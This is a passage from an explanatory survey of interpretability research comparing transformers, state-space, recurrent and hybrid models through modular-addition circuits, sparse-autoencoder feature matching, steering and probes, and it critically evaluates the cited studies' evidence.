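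Adding two vectors from the same embedding table loses information, because the network can no longer tell which number came first, and the vectors for numbers on opposite sides of a circle cancel. But this loss can't be the only reason for the difference. Zhong and colleagues also tried giving the first and second numbers separate embedding tables before adding the vectors. That network could store the two numbers in different dimensions, so it could compute anything the concatenating network could, yet it still behaved roughly like the network with one shared table. The way the inputs are joined therefore seems to affect which solution training finds, even when both solutions are available.

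Comparisons between architectures can therefore mislead. A researcher who compared a transformer with an MLP that concatenates its inputs might attribute their differences to attention, even though an MLP that adds its inputs would have been much closer to the transformer.

### When two computations are the same

Whether the networks learn the same algorithm depends on how detailed the description is. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any network can be described with a single hidden variable that holds its output. At that level of detail, all networks that add correctly are the same. McCracken and colleagues' description also includes the frequencies, and the MLPs and transformers still match. In more detailed descriptions, the concatenating MLP differs from the other networks in the shape of its first layer, and networks with constant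 and learned attention differ in their individual neurons and gradients.

More detail isn't always better, because some differences between circuits come only from how a researcher wrote them down. The same paper notes that changing the coordinates of the hidden variables gives a different circuit that is equally faithful to the network. Differences that change how a network responds to damage are more substantial. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle, networks with constant attention failed on nearly opposite inputs, while those with learned attention did not. To predict such failures, an engineer would need to treat these networks as different, even if both combine several frequencies to find the answer.

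The evidence comes from one artificial task, mostly with a modulus of 59 and networks of one to four layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a large language model, also has circular representations of numbers, and Goodfire's *neural geometry* (2026) describes a module in it that uses them for addition. But having circular representations in common does not establish that two networks use the same algorithm, since the Clock and Pizza algorithms both start from them.

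## Learned features in transformers, recurrent models and state-space models

A researcher can test a modular-addition network on every possible input, but a language model has far too many possible inputs for that. Comparisons of language models therefore usually begin with features, the properties of a text that a network represents internally. Two architectures whose features respond to the same words probably extract similar information. However, the main tool for finding features gives different results each time someone trains it, and this variation can look like a difference between architectures.

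### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Single neurons are poor units for this comparison because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate them. It takes an activation vector $x$ from one place in a trained network and rebuilds it from a long list of learned directions, called a dictionary, using only a few of them at a time:

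$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x+b_{enc}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{dec}\,f+b_{dec}$$

Each entry of $f$ is the strength of one feature, and the corresponding column of $W_{dec}$ is that feature's direction. Training minimises the error of the copy plus a penalty on active features:

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

A variant called the TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ strongest features for each token.

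Suppose $x$ is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild $x$ exactly from 3 of the first and 4 of the second, or from 5 of the third. The strengths add up to 7 with two features and 5 with one, so the penalty is lower for the single feature. If the dictionary lacked the third direction, the SAE could rebuild $x$ just as accurately from the other two. To find out what a feature represents, researchers read the passages in which it is strongest, or use a language model to do so.

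### Matching features between Pythia and Mamba

The universality hypothesis holds that different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and algorithms. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, tested it on Pythia-160M, a transformer, and a Mamba model with 130 million parameters. Mamba is a state-space model. It has no attention and reads a text from left to right, storing what it needs in a state of fixed size:

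$$h_i=F_a(c_i)\circ h_{i-1}+F_b(c_i)$$

Here $h_i$ is the state after token $i$, and $c_i$ is a vector that mixes the token with the few tokens before it. $F_a$ determines how much of the old state to keep, and $F_b$ determines what to add.

Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features after each of Pythia's 12 layers and each of Mamba's 24. They could not compare the features' directions, because each network has its own coordinates, so they compared when the features were active. Both models split text into the same tokens. For each Pythia feature $i$, Wang and colleagues looked for the Mamba feature $j$ whose activations had the highest correlation with it over a million tokens:

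$$\rho_i=\max_j\ \mathrm{corr}\left(v_i^{\text{Pythia}},\,v_j^{\text{Mamba}}\right)$$

where $v$ lists a feature's strength at every token. If one feature has strengths of 0, 5, 0 and 2 on four tokens and another has 0, 10, 0 and 4, their correlation is 1, because only the pattern counts.

They repeated the search with a second Pythia model trained from a different random seed, and with a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia model.

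| Pythia's features compared with | What differs | Mean best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same Pythia model | SAE training | 0.81 |
| SAEs on a retrained Pythia model | SAE and model training | 0.76 |
| SAEs on Mamba | SAE training, model training and architecture | 0.74 |

The average correlation between Pythia's features and their closest matches in Mamba was 0.74, only 0.02 lower than when the transformer was retrained. Even when the language model stayed the same, the average was 0.81, so most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation of 1 appeared without any change of model. More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. A search among individual neurons found almost no similarity between the models.

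The true effect of the architecture may be somewhat larger than 0.02. Mamba has twice as many layers as the retrained Pythia model, so the search had 589,824 candidates in Mamba and 294,912 in Pythia, and a larger pool tends to contain a closer best match. The closest matches are also mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as an opening bracket. Two networks that receive the same tokens could easily share such features, even if they process the tokens differently afterwards. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and most features with correlations below 0.2 had no clear meaning.

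Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by subtracting each feature's best correlation in the retrained Pythia model from its best correlation in Mamba. The difference was near zero for more than 60% of features. They did not run the same search on an untrained network, which would have shown how many matches come from the tokens alone.

Matching features also appeared at similar relative depths. A feature in Pythia's layer 4 was most likely to have its match around Mamba's layer 8. RWKV, a recurrent language model, gave similar but slightly lower results. Wang and colleagues do not conclude that RWKV is less like a transformer, because the SAE training could explain the difference.

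### A larger comparison with weaker evidence

In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, Nagaraj, Joshi and colleagues (2026) report that 99.98% of the features in a Mamba model were "aligned" with features in Pythia-70M. They recorded only whether a feature was active on each of 10 million tokens. They then compared features using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both features were active divided by the number on which at least one was.

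Nagaraj and colleagues chose 0.35 as the threshold for alignment after seeing that the best scores for Mamba's features ranged from 0.23 to 0.41. If two features are active equally often, a score of 0.41 means they share about 58% of their active tokens. But unrelated features can also score 0.41. For example, a Mamba feature active on every token would get this score against any Pythia feature active on 41% of tokens. The scores might therefore reflect how often features are active instead of what they respond to. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they have no baseline from random pairs. They also did not compare two transformers, and their dictionaries differed in size (12,288 features for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia). Wang and colleagues' smaller experiment is better evidence for universality because it measures the effect of retraining.

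### The same circuit, one position later

Two networks can have similar features but use them differently, so Wang and colleagues also compared a circuit that continues repeated patterns. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace wrote" and later "Ada", a language model tends to predict "Lovelace". In transformers, two attention heads usually do this. The first adds information about "Ada" to the vector at "Lovelace". When "Ada" appears again, the second head, called an induction head, attends to "Lovelace" and copies it.

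To find the corresponding circuit in Mamba, Wang and colleagues used random sequences of the form A B … A. They ran the model on a sequence, replaced one internal vector with its value from a run with a different B, and measured the change in the logit of the correct B. Replacing the state in layer 17 lowered the logit by 8 to 10, while layer 20 had a smaller effect and the other layers had little. They then replaced the vector that enters layer 17's state at one position at a time:

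| Position | In the example | Change in the logit of B |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ada | 0 |
| B | Lovelace | about 0 |
| One after B | wrote | −9.1 to −16.8 |
| Two after B | the next word | −0.3 to 0.5 |

When Mamba reads "Ada Lovelace wrote", it stores the link between "Ada" and "Lovelace" in its state at "wrote", one position after "Lovelace". Before each state update, a short convolution mixes the current token with the few before it, so the vector at "wrote" contains both names. When "Ada" appears again, the model retrieves "Lovelace" from the state.

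Wang and colleagues describe this as the same algorithm implemented slightly differently. They found the same delay in a second task, in which the model has to work out who received a gift. They do not know what causes it, since Mamba could in principle write the information at B itself. Because of the delay, an explanation method that scored positions by what they add to the state would highlight "wrote" when the information came from "Lovelace". Attention weights in a recurrent encoder can mislead in the same way.

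### Steering, lenses and probes

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) applied three interpretability tools for transformers to Mamba and RWKV. All three worked, largely because they need only a residual stream, which Mamba and RWKV also have. The residual stream is the running vector to which each layer adds its output.

A steering vector changes a model's behaviour while it runs. To calculate it, researchers collect prompts in which the answer shows a behaviour $z$, such as agreeing to be corrected, and matching prompts in which it does not. They subtract the average activations at layer $\ell$:

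$$\mathrm{act}_\ell=\mathbb{E}[h_\ell\mid z]-\mathbb{E}[h_\ell\mid\neg z]$$

They then add a multiple of this vector to the residual stream. Paulo and colleagues compared Mamba 2.8B with BTLM-3B, a transformer trained on the same text. At the best layer for each behaviour, the largest change in a behaviour's probability was 0.15 in Mamba and 0.20 in BTLM. Flattery and refusal hardly changed in several models. RWKV responded less strongly than Llama 2, but more consistently from layer to layer.

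Paulo and colleagues also calculated steering vectors for the recurrent state, which a transformer does not have. They usually added the vector at every token, but in some demonstrations they changed the state only once, just before the answer. A state vector contrasting "Use French" with "Write in English" caused RWKV to write its story about dogs in French. Steering the state and the residual stream together had a slightly larger effect than steering either alone, but less than the sum of their separate effects. One probable reason is that changing the residual stream also alters the state.

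The tuned lens shows what a model would predict if it stopped at a middle layer. For each layer, researchers train a linear map that converts the layer's vector into a form that the model's final layer can decode. In Mamba and RWKV, as in transformers, these early predictions improved steadily with depth. Mamba's early layers mostly returned the input word itself. This happens because Mamba uses the same matrix to embed words and to predict them, not because it is recurrent. With a shared matrix, an early vector still resembles the word it came from.

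The third tool was a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a model's activations. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and wrongly when it mentioned Bob. Probes trained only on easy Alice prompts still identified the correct answers to hard Bob prompts, with AUCs above 0.7. Mamba and BTLM gave similar results. As with transformers, these results show that the correct answer is present in the activations, but not how either model computes it.

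### Steering inside a state-space model

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried to improve Mamba by changing its recurrent layers directly. They identified layer 20 of a 130-million-parameter model as a bottleneck and selected the 668 of its 768 components that varied strongly with the model's updates to its state. Without retraining, they multiplied 435 of these by 5 and another 155 by 2. This changed 77% of the layer's components, so the intervention is less targeted than the word "bottleneck" suggests.

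The reported improvement averages 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks, but some figures conflict. For Mamba, the text gives an average improvement of 23.32% and a largest improvement of 17.5%, on the instruction-following test IFEval. An average cannot exceed the largest value, so at least one number is wrong or uses a different scale. A separate table lists the same IFEval accuracy, 72.5%, with and without steering.

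Sunku Mohan and colleagues also claim that Mamba stores facts in fewer components than a transformer does. When they disabled components related to factual knowledge, Mamba's perplexity on questions about capital cities rose from 40 to 231 (lower is better). The transformer's perplexity fell from 121 to 79, and it fell for seven of the nine kinds of fact. The transformer probably did not need the disabled components for these facts, so the comparison does not support the claim.

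They then redesigned the model and trained it from scratch. The new version did better on tests of long texts, but they made seven kinds of change at once and did not test each one separately. These texts had only 100 to 1,000 tokens.

### Features written into a hybrid model's state

Hybrid models combine recurrent layers with attention. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, studied the recurrent layers of the hybrid Qwen3.5, which use a design called Gated DeltaNet. Their state is a matrix. For each token, the layer computes a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$ and adds a multiple of the product $k_tv_t^\top$ to the state. For example, $k=(1,2)$ and $v=(3,1)$ give

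$$kv^\top=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\6&2\end{pmatrix}$$

An ordinary SAE could treat the matrix as one long vector, but its features would usually not be products of two vectors, as each write is, so they could not replace a single write. Young required each feature to be such a product, which also reduces the numbers needed per feature from 16,384 to 256.

To test the features, Young replaced one of the model's writes with the strongest feature at that token. In 92.4% of 4,851 cases, the final predictions were closer to the original than when Young deleted the write. Deletion is a low standard, though, because a feature can pass this test and still change the predictions considerably. In layer 9, the median KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.40 with the feature and 1.09 with deletion, but in layer 1 it was 2.07 and 2.82.

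Young also used the features to steer generated text. A write three times the normal size, repeated at three positions, made chosen words appear in every continuation, up from 33.3%. The replacement test also worked on Mamba-2, a later Mamba model, with a success rate of 88.1%, but steering its generated text did not work. Replacement performed at chance level in the tested layer of a larger Qwen model.

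The experiments leave out Qwen's attention layers. Comparing the two kinds of layer within a hybrid would be useful because both belong to one network and learn from the same data. This would avoid many of the differences between Pythia and Mamba, though the layers would still differ in position and input.

### Two SAEs on one model

Much of the mismatch between models comes from the SAEs themselves. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the SAE's random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with about 32,000 features, trained on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features, while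 SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a typical SAE's features had no counterpart in any other run.

Some features without a counterpart were meaningful. For example, one run had a clear feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, whose closest match in another run was a vague feature for parts of words. A researcher who found the first feature in a transformer but not in Mamba might attribute the difference to architecture, although retraining the SAE alone could have made the feature disappear.

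Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the other runs. This figure is not directly comparable with the 42%, because they used a different model, smaller dictionaries and only the decoder directions. The next table shows how stability depends on the type of SAE. Stable features are those that reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable features are those that reappeared in at most 5%.

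| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (learned thresholds) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The ReLU SAE was the most stable but described the activations less accurately. Wang and colleagues used ReLU SAEs, which may have helped them find matches. With much more training, the share of unstable features in a TopK SAE levelled off at about 8%.

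Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features had little effect on GPT-2's predictions, even when they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. The unstable features also lay in a similar region of the activation space in every run, so each run divided roughly the same region into different features.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in many directions and 20 lay in one plane. The 80 reappeared almost every time, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A comparison that matches features one by one can therefore miss information that two networks share. They do not claim that every unstable feature has this cause.

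They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few features were stable, but automatic descriptions of them could still score well, so a plausible description is not evidence that a feature is real. One remedy is to pool features from several runs and keep those that reappear most often. After brief further training, SAEs built from these features were more stable than ordinary ones and about as accurate. A comparison between architectures could start with such features.

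### MLP and attention layers in one transformer

Only attention moves information between tokens, so the features in an attention layer's output can describe words elsewhere in the text. In "Marie Curie shared her first prize", the attention output at "her" might contain a feature for Marie Curie. An MLP layer can have a similar feature, but only after an earlier attention layer has brought the information to that position.

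These SAE studies provide little direct evidence on whether attention and MLP layers learn different features. Paulo and Belrose compared MLP layers with the residual stream, which combines the outputs of both. MLP features agreed more between seeds than residual-stream features in GPT-2 and SmolLM, but not in Pythia. Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier findings that attention outputs occupy relatively few dimensions, and suggest that this may contribute to the regions where unstable features occur. If so, features from attention outputs should be harder to reproduce than features from MLP outputs. Testing this would require training SAEs of the same size on the attention and MLP outputs of the same transformer block, with several seeds each.

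### Networks designed to be interpretable

Another option is to design the network so that its parts are easier to understand. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer transformer on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active for any token. A language model described each of 100 neurons from the passages that activated it most, then used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in other passages. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense transformer that predicted text equally well, and 50% for guessing.

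The improvement required an MLP eight times as wide as that dense model's. Width alone did not explain it, because a dense model with equally wide layers scored only 66.7%. However, Korznikov and colleagues compared neurons with neurons, whereas researchers studying a dense model would usually look at SAE features.

Small groups of neurons also accounted for particular predictions. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicted "eat" with a probability of 0.98. Eleven neurons were enough to reproduce 95% of that probability, and removing them lowered the probability to 20% of its original value. In 14 of 15 further examples, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to reproduce at least 95% of the probability.

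This network also allows a rare test of SAEs, because its neurons and the directions they add are known. Korznikov and colleagues gave an SAE the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. The average cosine similarity between each neuron's true direction and the closest SAE direction was only 0.465. A transcoder, which learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, reached 0.709. An SAE receives only the output, and several combinations of directions can produce nearly the same output, as with the vector (3, 4). The low similarity is a reason not to treat a list of SAE features as a list of a network's working parts.

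Another design sets most of the weights to zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports circuits about 16 times smaller than in dense transformers with a similar training loss. Researchers could use its "bridges", linear maps trained between a sparse and a dense model, to study the dense model through the sparse one. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many of the nonzero weights could be explained one at a time, which was not true of a dense control model.

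*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model with a layer of named concepts just before its output. The company Guide Labs built the model and compiled a library of more than 33,000 concepts to label its training text. The layer also has a part for information that no named concept covers. The layer's parts are added together, so each output logit is the exact sum of their contributions. A logit of 3 might consist of 1.8 from "France", 0.7 from "capital cities" and 0.5 from the unnamed part. This is a form of conservation at the last step, like Grad-CAM's on ResNet-50, and it does not explain how the transformer underneath computed that "France" was relevant. Steerling is also trained on partly masked text, so explanation methods can mask words without creating inputs unlike its training data.

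According to Madsen and colleagues, the concept layer accounts for 4% of the model's parameters. They trained models of different sizes with and without the layer and found that it reduced performance slightly, by an amount that did not grow with model size. Steerling's average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This second comparison doesn't show how much interpretability reduces performance, because the other models also had more training. All these figures come from the model's developer.

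None of these projects seems to have tested whether its design reduces variation between training runs. Korznikov and colleagues released 35 models of different widths and sparsities, but trained them all with the same random seed and data order. Reading neurons directly avoids the randomness of training an SAE, but another run of the network could still give its neurons different roles. With a concept layer, "France" refers to the same labelled concept in every run, so concepts don't need to be matched between runs. Two runs could still give that concept different weights for the same prediction, or put different information in the unlabelled part.
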